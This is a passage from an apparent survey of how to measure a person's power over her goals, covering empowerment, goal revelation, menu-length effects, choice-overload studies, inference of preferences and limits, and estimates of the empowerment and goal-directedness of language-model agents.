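Ordinary mutual information between actions and trajectory would also limit how much the trajectory can reveal about the goal, but feedback can raise it above the channel capacity, as with the clerk who records coin tosses.

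The third inequality holds because empowerment is defined as a maximum over ways of acting, and the person's actual behavior, averaged over her goals, is one of those ways.

The two versions of the lamp show where an agent's errors enter the chain. The figures are in bits, for $\zeta = 1$ and equally likely goals.

| | Faulty wiring, steady hand | Sound wiring, unsteady hand |
|---|---|---|
| Individual power | 0.85 | 0.85 |
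| Floor | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Goal revelation | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Directed information | 0.53 | 1 |
| Capacity | 0.53 | 1 |

With the unsteady hand, the goal accounts for 0.53 bits of the directed information and the slips for the other 0.47.

Individual power exceeds the capacity in the first column, but the floor does not. Individual power adds up chances of success as though each were a fraction of a goal, whereas the floor also subtracts the uncertainty that failures create. If individual power isn't negative, we can rewrite the floor as

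$$B = c\,I + (1-c)\log_2\frac{N - 2^{I}}{N-1}.$$

The second term is never positive, so the floor is at most $c$ times the individual power. With the unreliable warehouse machine, individual power is 3.36 bits, but $c$ is 0.01 and the floor is 0.02 bits, which exactly equals the capacity. A larger $\zeta$ makes the floor less tight. For the lamp, the floor falls from 0.53 to 0.30 bits at $\zeta = 2$, although the woman succeeds just as often.

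### The board of switches

A high channel capacity does not guarantee that a person can attain anything she wants. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person wants to be in one of four rooms and has three steps. A machine can let her use either the doors or a board of seven switches that control nothing else.

If the machine chooses the board, she can flip one of the switches or leave them alone at each step. This gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, so the capacity is 9 bits. But the doors stay shut, so whichever room she wants, she tries its door and nothing happens. Her goal revelation and all her capabilities are therefore zero.

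If the machine chooses the doors, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay outside. That makes 13 possible histories and a capacity of 3.70 bits. She can now reach whichever room she wants, so her goal revelation is 2 bits, the most that four goals allow. A machine that maximised her empowerment would still choose the board. With 100 switches and ten steps, the board's capacity would be 66.6 bits, compared with 5.4 for the doors.

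The example depends on the list of goals, which includes the rooms and leaves out the switches. Heitzig and Potham's shortcut for individual power makes every state a goal, and with that list individual power is higher for the board too. Without discounting, if each state records the history so far and entering a room ends the episode, the board offers $1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585$ goals, or 9.2 bits, and the doors offer 16, or 4 bits. So using individual power avoids this mistake only if someone has already decided that the switches don't matter.

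### The crossed wires

A high goal revelation does not guarantee success either. Suppose a tenant's air conditioner has one button for heating and one for cooling. Each works 90% of the time, and otherwise the unit shuts down. An observer can tell from warm or cold air which the tenant wanted but learns nothing from a shutdown, so the tenant's goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Then an electrician crosses the wires. When the tenant wants heat, she presses the heating button and gets cold air 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the wires can still infer her goal whenever the unit runs, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Her capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove in general that swapping which goal leads to which outcome leaves goal revelation unchanged, so goal revelation alone cannot guarantee any level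 of success.

The tenant fails because she keeps trusting the labels. A perfect agent that knew the wires were crossed would press the other button and succeed as often as before, just as Riker's father can still influence his spiteful son if he knows about the spite. Crossing the wires therefore changes neither the capacity nor the perfect agent's individual power. It affects only measures that use a behaviour model in which the person doesn't adapt.

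In 2022, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues noticed a similar problem with interfaces that learn to assist their users. Randomly reassigning the keys doesn't change how much information the commands carry about the results. According to *Goal Revelation*, they added a term to the interface's objective, on the assumption that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive. This term would help with the crossed wires only if the tenant began to press the buttons less consistently.

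### A simulation with perfect agents

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the quantities in 1,000 randomly generated environments, which were not designed to separate them. Each environment had 50 states. In each state, the agent chose once among eight actions, each with its own randomly drawn probabilities for five outcomes. These outcomes were the agent's possible goals, and it always took the action most likely to achieve its current goal.

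The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. The average capacity was 0.585 bits, the average goal revelation 0.497 and the average floor 0.274. Average individual power at $\zeta = 1$ was 1.228 bits, about twice the capacity. The trajectories failed to reveal 1.825 bits, mostly because the outcomes were random. Two goals shared the same best action in about a third of the states, but this accounted for only 0.138 of those bits.

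The same state, out of 50, ranked highest on both capacity and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Random picks would match 2% of the time. Even when the top states differed, they were usually close. On average, the state with the highest floor had higher goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. Because the floor rises with individual power, the same state also ranked highest on both individual power and goal revelation in 41.8% of environments.

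These agents pursued their goals perfectly, so the results provide little evidence about limited agents. Their individual power equals the maximal leakage in every state and can't fall below the capacity. They also never act at random for a given goal, which makes directed information equal to goal revelation. The two would differ for an agent that acted partly at random, and an agent that misread the goal labels could have high goal revelation but never succeed. Every outcome was a goal, so no state could offer useless switches.

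### A floor from records of behaviour

The first floor needs a person's chance of attaining every goal on the list, including goals she has never pursued. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second one that a researcher can estimate from records of what people did. Divide the record into sessions, each with one goal. Let $P$ be the proportion of sessions in which the person attained the goal she was pursuing, and let $K$ be the average number of listed goals that a session satisfied, whether or not she was pursuing them. Then

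$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\ge\; P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}.$$

Suppose a household robot has a list of 16 goals, an average session satisfies two of them, and the robot achieves the user's goal in 80% of sessions. A session would satisfy a goal drawn at random from the list with probability $2/16 = 0.125$. The right-hand side measures how far 0.8 is from 0.125, which is about 1.72 bits out of a possible 4. This works because we keep only one fact about each session, whether it satisfied the goal, and discarding the rest cannot make it easier to distinguish pursuing the user's goal from chance.

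This version allows a session to satisfy several goals at once and needs no theory of how people choose. If people forget, misjudge or give up too early, $P$ falls. But the record has to show which goals each session satisfied. It also has to show which goal each person was pursuing, which individual power was meant to make unnecessary. The theorem assumes that all the listed goals are equally common, so if most users want coffee, a researcher would have to reweight the sessions. The value of $P$ also depends on which goals are listed and how the record is divided into sessions.

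The formula is also positive when people do worse than chance. If sessions with the robot still satisfied two goals on average but never the one the person wanted, the floor would be 0.19 bits, so anyone monitoring it should also check that $P$ is greater than $K/N$. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system to raise the number, because that would corrupt the measurement. Even without such training, $P$ can rise without people becoming any more able to achieve their goals. For example, if people learn that the robot can't iron and stop asking, those failures disappear from later sessions.

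## Whether more options can mean less power

The board of switches gave a person 512 possible histories, none of which she wanted. If every option instead served some goal she might have, adding another would seem harmless at worst, since she could ignore it. Under the principle economists call monotonicity, a set of options never gives less than a smaller set it contains. The axioms for counting options include a stricter version, in which two options always give more freedom than one.

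When a perfect agent gains an option, it can still choose the best of its old ones, so empowerment, POWER and the perfect agent's individual power can't fall. As with feasible strategies, this holds only if the new option leaves the old ones unchanged. For example, a robber gains nothing by threatening a bank clerk who can't open the vault at night. If the bank gives the clerk the code, a robber has a reason to threaten him, and the clerk may be less likely to get home safely, however well he chooses.

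A restricted maximum also obeys the principle if the agent's old strategies work as before when an option is added. The principle can fail if the new option interferes with them. Suppose a tourist wants trout and knows only one word of the local language, "fish". If trout is the only fish on the menu, she gets it every time by saying "fish". If the chef adds eel and the waiter has to guess which she means, her best feasible chance of trout falls to one half, whereas a perfect agent would say "trout" and get it every time.

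If power is measured by what the agent would actually do, a new option can reduce the agent's measured power even when ignoring the option takes no effort, because the agent may not ignore it.

### The best length for a menu

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives an example in which extra options lower power, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* repeats it. A machine decides how many options, $k$, to offer a person. Each option is certain to achieve a different goal, and she follows Boltzmann choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. The option that serves her goal has a value of 1 and the others 0, so she picks the right one with probability

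$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

Each wrong option attracts little of her choice, but together they attract more as the list grows. Without a discount, her capability for each of the $k$ goals is $p_k$, and her individual power is

$$I(k) = \log_2\!\left(k\,p_k^{\zeta}\right) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

The first term rises with $k$ and the second falls. If we treat $k$ as continuous, the two effects balance when

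$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k^* = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, $k^*$ is about 19. Her power is 1.80 bits with 5 options, 2.40 with 19 and 1.51 with 100. Channel capacity keeps rising, to 6.64 bits with 100 options. Heitzig and Potham conclude that a machine guided by capacity would offer as many options as possible, while one guided by their measure would avoid overwhelming people.

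But 19 options may already be overwhelming, since she picks the wrong one 47% of the time. Substituting $k^*$ into the formula for $p_k$ shows that her chance of success at the peak is always slightly more than $(\zeta-1)/\zeta$, which is one half when $\zeta = 2$ and two thirds when $\zeta = 3$. The measure peaks at such a high failure rate because each new option adds a goal to the sum.

The best length also depends heavily on $\beta$. It is about 6 options when $\beta$ is 2 and 54 when $\beta$ is 4. But her power falls slowly as the length moves away from the best one. If the machine overestimated her $\beta$ as 4 and offered 54 options, she would have 2.03 bits instead of 2.40.

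### Other ways of going wrong

The peak depends on the theory of error as well as on the numbers. The following variants are worked out here from Heitzig and Potham's formula and are not in their paper. All figures are in bits.

| | 5 options | 19 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 2.32 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| Boltzmann choice, $\beta = 3$, $\zeta = 2$ | 1.80 | 2.40 | 1.51 |
| Boltzmann choice, $\beta = 3$, $\zeta = 1$ | 2.06 | 3.32 | 4.08 |
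| Wrong one time in ten, $\zeta = 2$ | 2.02 | 3.94 | 6.34 |
| Considers five options at random, $\zeta = 2$ | 2.32 | 0.40 | −2.00 |

With $\zeta = 1$, power never falls as the list grows. It levels off near 4.33 bits, because $k\,p_k$ approaches $e^{\beta}$, whose base-2 logarithm is $\beta$ converted from nats to bits. So whether the same person making the same mistakes loses power on a long list depends on how much weight we give to reliability.

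Now suppose she always finds the right button, but her finger slips one time in ten however long the list is. With $\zeta = 2$, her power is then $\log_2 k - 0.30$ bits, which rises without limit as $k$ grows. *A Fair Objective* assumes a fixed error rate in another example, about a machine that asks people to confirm their orders. Under the same assumption, menus would have no best length.

The last row describes someone who can consider only five options and picks them at random, like the cook who opens five tins in random order. She loses one bit each time the list doubles. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) proposes a related model of a person who can properly evaluate only a certain number of options and gives any others equal probabilities. The paper's measure, "effective information", rises until the list reaches that number, then falls.

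In all these cases, doubling the number of options adds one bit of power, and any fall in the success rate reduces it. With $\zeta = 2$, power rises overall if the success rate stays above 71% of its former value, since $0.71^2$ is about one half. With $\zeta = 1$, the success rate only has to stay above half its former value.

The test also shows that the menu example, by fixing $\beta$, assumes she tries no harder on a long list than on a short one. To keep her success rate constant, $\beta$ would have to rise by about 0.69 each time a long list doubled in length. She might manage this if she can take more time over a longer list, and the fixed error rate would then describe her better than a fixed $\beta$.

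### Nineteen buttons for tea

Boltzmann choice also handles duplicate options poorly. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for coffee and one for tea, and its user has a $\beta$ of 3. She gets the drink she wants 95% of the time, so with $\zeta = 2$ her power over the two drinks is 0.86 bits. The owner then replaces the tea button with 19 identical tea buttons. She now gets tea 99.7% of the time when she wants it, but she gets coffee only 51% of the time when she wants that, because each tea button has its own chance of being pressed. Her power falls to 0.33 bits, though she has the same two drinks available and can presumably see that the tea buttons are identical.

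Economists have known about this problem since 1960, when Gérard Debreu raised it against a similar choice rule. A default policy can solve it. Ortega and colleagues show that when an agent searches at random, splitting an option into finer ones does not change the agent's chance of accepting an option, provided that the parts divide the original option's default probability among them and have matching utilities. If the 19 tea buttons split the old tea button's default probability of one half, she gets coffee 95% of the time again. But someone has to decide which options are duplicates, and people may disagree about whether two brands of tea are the same drink.

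The best menu length also depends on the default probabilities. The derivation gives every option the same weight. Suppose instead that 19 of the 100 options are familiar and share 99% of the default probability equally, while the 81 unfamiliar ones share the remaining 1%. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, her power is 2.39 bits, almost the same as with the 19 alone, compared with 1.51 bits when all 100 have equal weight. Lengthening the menu therefore makes little difference to the power of someone who hardly ever thinks of the extra options.

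### Economists on wanting fewer options

Economists have studied a similar problem by asking which menus people would prefer to choose from later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, kept monotonicity and gave up an assumption he called "revealed preference", under which two menus combined are no better than the better of the two. Suppose a hiker booking a mountain hut prefers one that serves only tea to one that serves only beer. The assumption implies that a hut serving both is worth no more to him than the one with tea. But if he doesn't know what he'll want after the climb, he may strictly prefer the hut with both.

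Kreps's hiker can be described as uncertain about his future tastes but sure to choose the best drink once he knows them. The value of a menu $A$ is then

$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \max_{x \in A} u(x,s),$$

where $s$ is a possible future taste and $u(x,s)$ is how much he would enjoy $x$ if he had it, scaled by how much that taste counts. This has the same structure as POWER, which averages the best result over many reward functions, and it can't fall when the menu grows.

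Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, made it costly for people to discover their tastes. Before choosing, a person picks a way of thinking, $T$, which tells her something about what she would enjoy and costs her $c(T)$. The value of a menu is

$$V(A) = \max_{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{x \in A} \mathbb{E}[U(x) \mid T]\big] - c(T)\Big).$$

Under the formula, adding options to a menu never lowers its value, because the agent can think about the larger menu exactly as she would have thought about the smaller one and ignore the rest. Ergin and Sarver note that this assumes reading the menu takes no effort. They also note that regret or temptation could lead people to prefer fewer options, but they leave both out of the model.

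They give up the independence axiom, which requires that if one menu is at least as good as another, it remains so when each is mixed with the same third menu in the same proportions. Their example is a coin toss between a seafood restaurant and a steak restaurant. Suppose that each serves two dishes, that the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that the diner has time to think about only one restaurant. If she knows where she is going, she can work out which dish is right and get 1. If she has to choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss, she must guess for one of them, so the plan is worth 0.75 on average. Independence would require the plan to be worth 1, the same as either restaurant alone.

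Ortoleva (2013), in *The price of flexibility*, went further and dropped monotonicity. In the example from his 2008 working paper, one phone company offers three plans, a second offers those three plus three more, and a third offers all six plus 34 others. A customer may prefer the second company because she wants a good selection but dreads comparing 40 plans. Ortoleva subtracts a cost of thinking from the value of a menu's contents. In the version of his model that bears on this example, adding options never lowers the value of the contents, but the customer may still prefer the smaller menu.

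To separate the two parts, he considers a person who has to choose from both menus $A$ and $B$ in advance and will receive each choice with probability one half. Suppose she wants a slightly higher probability of receiving her choice from $A$. She has to think about both menus either way, so this preference must come from liking the contents of $A$ more, not from a wish to avoid thinking.

Ortoleva's model differs from Ergin and Sarver's in that the customer may expect to think more than is worthwhile when she sees 40 plans, since she can't count on herself to ignore 34 of them. The same difference separates a restricted maximum from a measure of what the agent would actually achieve.

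But a longer list doesn't always require more thought. Ortoleva points out that adding "get ten million dollars" to a wine list would make the choice easier. He also distinguishes the effort of finding an option from the effort of working out what one wants. A measure of power that takes each goal as given includes only the first. A customer who already knows she wants the cheapest plan for 200 minutes still has to find it among the 40.

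### The jam study and its successors

In a field experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, a tasting booth in a Californian grocery shop displayed either 6 or 24 jams. Ortoleva reports that 30% of the customers who approached the small display bought jam, compared with 3% at the large one. The large display attracted more passers-by, about 60% instead of 40%, and some of them may have been merely curious. But the share of all passers-by who bought jam was still lower with the large display, about 2% compared with 12%.

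Those figures measure purchases, which are weak evidence about power, since a shopper who left without buying may have got what she wanted. Few of the shoppers had set out to buy a particular jam, so the study also doesn't show how often someone who wanted raspberry would have failed to find it among 24 jams.

Ortoleva also describes a 2006 experiment by Salgado in which people chose from 50 lotteries. Before choosing, they could ask a computer to replace the 50 with five picked at random, without seeing which five. Of the participants, 48% did so, compared with 32% when the original list had 25 lotteries. The results were much the same whether or not people knew they would later learn which lottery had been best. This counts against fear of regret as the explanation.

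This is good evidence that some people will give up options to avoid a hard choice, but it doesn't show that they gained power. Someone with a $\beta$ of 3 who wanted one particular lottery would pick it from the full list with probability 0.29. The random five would include it one time in ten, so her chance would fall to 0.08. She would lose much less if she only wanted a good lottery. If the lotteries' values were independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, the best of five would average 0.83 and the best of 50 would average 0.98, so the shorter list would spare her 45 comparisons with only a small loss in value.

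Later reviews found no general tendency for large menus to put people off. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of more options was close to zero, but results varied widely between studies. The jam study is therefore a poor guide to the general effect, although an average near zero could combine harm in some conditions with benefits in others.

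Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for such conditions in 2015, using 99 observations from about 7,200 people. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, or people were unsure of their preferences or mainly wanted to save effort. After accounting for these factors, they found a significant overall effect. Both reviews covered outcomes such as satisfaction, regret and putting off a decision, which don't show directly whether people achieved their goals.

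Two of Chernev and colleagues' four conditions largely disappear in a measure of power, because it is based on how a person would act if she had a given goal. She therefore knows what she wants, and is normally assumed to be trying to get it. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) presents a model of indecision that suggests how much having a specific goal may matter. In the model, people are most likely to put off choosing when all the options are equally good. Adding more such options makes delay more likely, though each addition has less effect than the last. Making one of two equally attractive options slightly worse can prompt a decision. This kind of tie doesn't arise for someone looking for one particular jam.

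Complexity and difficulty remain, and they affect which behaviour model to use. Research on simple, practised choices favours an error rate that stays roughly constant as options are added. In 1952, the psychologist William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, with up to ten lamps. Their reaction time grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of lamps, and they made more mistakes when they hurried. People can apparently stay accurate on a longer list by taking more time. The fixed error rate is therefore the better model for someone who knows what she wants, recognises it on sight and isn't rushed. More options give such a person more power.

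A patient who has an hour to choose among 40 insurance policies, each with its own exclusions, can't give each policy as much attention as she could if there were only five, so her chance of picking the one that covers her illness probably falls as the list grows. Boltzmann choice with a fixed $\beta$, or a model in which she considers a fixed number of policies, seems to fit her situation better. But the overload experiments didn't measure how often people with a known goal succeeded at each menu length, so we can't use them to determine which of these two models is right or whether her power peaks at 6 policies or 19.

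## Finding out what an agent's limits are

To work out that 19 options is the best menu length for someone, a designer has to know that the person's $\beta$ is 3 and how they would act on goals they have never had. Past behaviour provides some evidence, but people rarely state their goals, and a skilled person who wants one thing can behave exactly like an unskilled person who wants another.

### What Alice wanted

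*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding, and her call fits two explanations. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens.

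The two explanations also give Alice different amounts of power. Suppose Bob doesn't have the tens, and the possible goals are that Alice wins the pot and that Bob does. If she judges by the cards, she would call to win and fold to let Bob win. She would succeed either way, which gives her 1 bit of individual power. If she judges by Bob's confidence, she would fold when she wanted the money and call when she wanted him to have it, so her capability for each goal is 0. She may instead always call, whatever she wants. Her capabilities would then be 1 and 0, which gives her 0 bits.

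Armstrong and Mindermann show that watching Alice for longer isn't enough to find out what her limits are. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Every $R$ is compatible with $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$. This holds even if the observer knows what Alice would do in every situation. In practice, her friends could probably tell what she wanted by seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this only because they already share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong.

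Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program also yields $\pi$ with little extra work, so it can't be much shorter than a program for $\pi$ alone. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

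- Alice wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- Alice wants to do exactly what she does, and always does what she wants.
- Alice wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always does what she wants least.

A believable explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. They do show that, in any reasonable programming language, for every believable explanation there is an explanation of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

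### Telling people what to want

An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by setting the goal. If Alice agrees to play for money, the experimenter knows $R$, and her play shows how her planner acts on it. If she then tries to let Bob win in a second experiment, her play shows how the planner acts on another goal. With enough instructions, the experimenter could build the whole behaviour model one goal at a time.

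This works only if Alice adopts the goal. A bored participant who plays badly may look the same as one who is trying her best. Paying Alice for success makes boredom less likely, but her play alone can't confirm that she is trying. People also learn from each attempt, so after 20 goals she may be a better player than she was when the experimenter set out to measure her power. Nobody has time to try every goal on a long list, so most of the behaviour model has to come from a theory of how she chooses, fitted to the few goals she has tried.

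### Fitting a rationality parameter

The simplest such theory is Boltzmann choice, which has one parameter to estimate. If the right option has a value of 1 and the others 0, and a person picks the right one of $k$ options with frequency $f$, then

$$\beta = \ln \frac{f\,(k-1)}{1-f}.$$

Suppose a woman presses the right button on a two-button drinks machine 95% of the time. Her $\beta$ is then $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. With that $\beta$, she should find the right button on a 100-button machine only 16% of the time. But if the buttons have clear labels and she isn't in a hurry, she may well succeed 95% of the time there too, which gives a $\beta$ of 7.54. A researcher who treated $\beta$ as a fixed trait and measured it on the small machine would badly underestimate her power at the large one.

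Assuming Boltzmann choice can also lead an observer to mistake an error for a preference. Suppose a man drives home the long way every evening because he has forgotten about a new bridge. The model treats errors as random, so the same choice every evening counts as strong evidence that he prefers the long way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that repeated errors lead to this kind of false inference.

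Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, identify another weakness of Boltzmann choice. They imagine a maze where an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue star when the route to the orange one is just as short and harder to find. Under Boltzmann choice, the agent's behaviour depends only on how good each action is, so a fixed $\beta$ can't explain the change.

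Their alternative is to estimate how long an agent thinks. They assume that it uses an anytime algorithm, a method of searching that has some answer ready whenever it stops. If $b$ is the number of search steps, the probability of an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_b p(b)\,\pi_b(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_b$ is the agent's policy if it stops after $b$ steps. The researcher looks for the distribution $p(b)$ that best fits the observed actions. This is fast to compute because a search of 20 steps passes through the results of every shorter search on the way.

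Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in mazes, on people describing colours to a partner, and on people playing chess. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The models predicted the next move in the maze and in chess, and which of three colours the speaker meant in the colour game.

| | No search | Noise or exploration parameter | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|
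| Maze | 5 | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 42.1 | 43.8 | 44.2 |

The large advantage in the maze is unsurprising, because the simulated agents used exactly the kind of search the model assumes. They looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method recovered these depths almost perfectly, while the fitted $\beta$ was about the same for all of them. With human players, the models predicted almost equally well. The inferred budgets still made sense, since they were larger for stronger chess players and for players with more time per move. But if two theories of a person's limits predict her behaviour equally well for goals she has pursued, their accuracy gives us no reason to trust one over the other for goals she hasn't pursued.

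The chess budgets also increased with the strength of the opponent. People seem to think harder when they need to, so an estimated budget may describe the effort someone chose to make rather than the most she could make.

### How far ahead people plan

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied people's search more closely in a game like noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. Their model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and then searches the most promising continuations. It sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. After fitting the model separately to each of 40 players, van Opheusden and colleagues could predict 41% of the moves that they had left out of the fitting.

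Van Opheusden and colleagues then had 30 people play over five sessions. The players' estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points between the first session and the last. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile version showed the same two trends. A single rationality parameter would have combined planning depth and oversights, although a player who overlooks threats needs different help from one who doesn't look far enough ahead.

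In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but didn't play any better. The model suggests this was because they also overlooked more patterns at the longest time limit. So planning further ahead doesn't by itself show that someone is more likely to win.

The absolute numbers are less certain than the trends. The fitted depth was usually 4 to 6 moves, more than players said they planned and more than earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model often keeps searching after it has settled on a move and plans later moves only loosely.

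Depth also depends on the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in puzzles that required planning one to eight steps ahead, depending on the puzzle. In each group of puzzles, people's initial plans best matched a model that looked ahead only as far as necessary. Someone who plans two steps ahead in an easy puzzle may therefore be able to plan eight. Practice matters too. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models experienced players with van Opheusden and colleagues' search, at a depth of about five, and compares it with a simpler model of people new to a game. A measure of power that covers goals a person has never pursued would need the figures for beginners.

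### Whether people seek options

A behaviour model needs another way to explain what people do when they have no particular goal. They may be trying to increase their own options. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make up to 720 others. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

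Brändle and colleagues scored an element's empowerment by counting the different elements it can help to make, rather than by calculating a channel capacity. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to only one. Players were more likely to use a new element straight away if its score was high. They were also more likely to keep playing after making high-scoring elements. When the researchers controlled for those scores, they found that recent successes made players slightly more likely to stop. The effect of empowerment disappeared in a version of the game where the elements had no meaningful names. People seem to look for options only as far as they can foresee them from what they know about the world.

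It is harder to say whether players wanted options for their own sake. The obvious aim of the game is to find as many elements as possible, and a simulated player that followed the true empowerment scores found more than people did. Someone who cared only about the size of her collection would therefore also have reason to prefer "human" to "alien". According to *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Melnikoff and colleagues found that adults in other experiments also sought empowerment, and associated it with flow, a feeling of effortless mastery.

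### Rerunning an artificial agent

Several of these difficulties don't arise with artificial agents. A researcher can reset a program to exactly the same state, give it a different goal and run it again with no memory of the previous attempt. Its capability for each goal is then how often it succeeds, adjusted for delay.

This still takes many runs, and squaring the observed success frequencies can greatly overestimate power when the reliability exponent $\zeta$ is 2. Suppose a list has 1,000 goals and an agent reaches each with probability 0.001. The squares of these capabilities add up to 0.001. With ten runs per goal, about ten goals would show one success each, a frequency of 0.1, and the squared frequencies would add up to about 0.1. The estimated power would be more than 6 bits too high. A better estimate of $C^2$, the squared capability for a goal, is the share of pairs of runs at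 that goal in which both runs succeeded.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, took an approach that doesn't require a list of goals. Song and colleagues replaced the maximum in ordinary empowerment with "effective empowerment", the information that the agent's actual choices carry about later states:

$$I_{\pi}(A_t\,;\,S_* \mid S_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $A_t$ is its action in state $S_t$, and $S_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. Counting how often each action leads to each state works poorly with text, because two descriptions of the same state may use different words. Song and colleagues therefore convert the text to vectors and train a neural network to distinguish the futures that actually followed from futures taken from other runs. They do this with and without the action as an input, and estimate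 the quantity from the difference in the network's scores. On a small grid whose descriptions varied in wording, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

They also compared the agents' effective empowerment with the channel capacity. As they added boxes to the grid, or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, effective empowerment fell further below the capacity, and average reward fell too. Preventing an agent from reasoning in words before it acted reduced its effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid, and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi.

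Song and colleagues compared three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, on a set of realistic test websites. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of the four sites, with coefficients between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on moving around the site. With only three models compared, these correlations don't show much about agents in general.

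Such a correlation isn't guaranteed, because effective empowerment measures influence, not success. Suppose each of four buttons opens a different room, and an agent is told which room to open, with each room equally likely. An agent that presses buttons at random has 2 bits of effective empowerment, since the button it presses determines the room, but it opens the right room only a quarter of the time. An agent that always opens the right room also has 2 bits. Song and colleagues' theoretical link between their measure and average reward assumes Boltzmann choice with a $\beta$ above zero, which excludes the random agent. The weak agent in their illustration gets stuck in a loop. Failures of that kind lower both influence and success, which may explain the correlation.

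Song and colleagues also suggest using the measure to detect when an agent gains access to something important. In 182 runs on a site where the agent first had to find a username and password, typing valid login details scored an average of 0.365 bits, and typing invalid ones scored an average of −0.127. Valid details scored higher, as expected, but the exact quantity for an action is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative, so the negative average must include some estimation error.

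### Ability and the use of it

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish these explanations for language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They gave models tasks that required gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan, and tested the necessary skills separately on subtasks. They used the subtask results to estimate how well each model would do if it fully used its abilities, and compared this estimate with its actual performance. They define a model's goal-directedness as the extent to which it uses its abilities towards a given goal.

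Suppose a model measures a set of blocks correctly 90% of the time when that is its only task, and stacks them correctly 90% of the time when it knows their heights. If the errors are independent, it could do both 81% of the time, which is an estimate of its restricted maximum. If it succeeds at the whole task only 50% of the time, limited ability can't fully explain its failures, unless combining the two steps is a separate skill it lacks.

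Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed, and that prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance. Setting a goal by instruction therefore has some of the same problems for artificial agents as it does for people, since a model may understand an instruction without using its full ability to follow it. If a model also made little effort on the subtasks, the method would underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness.

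### Flattering models

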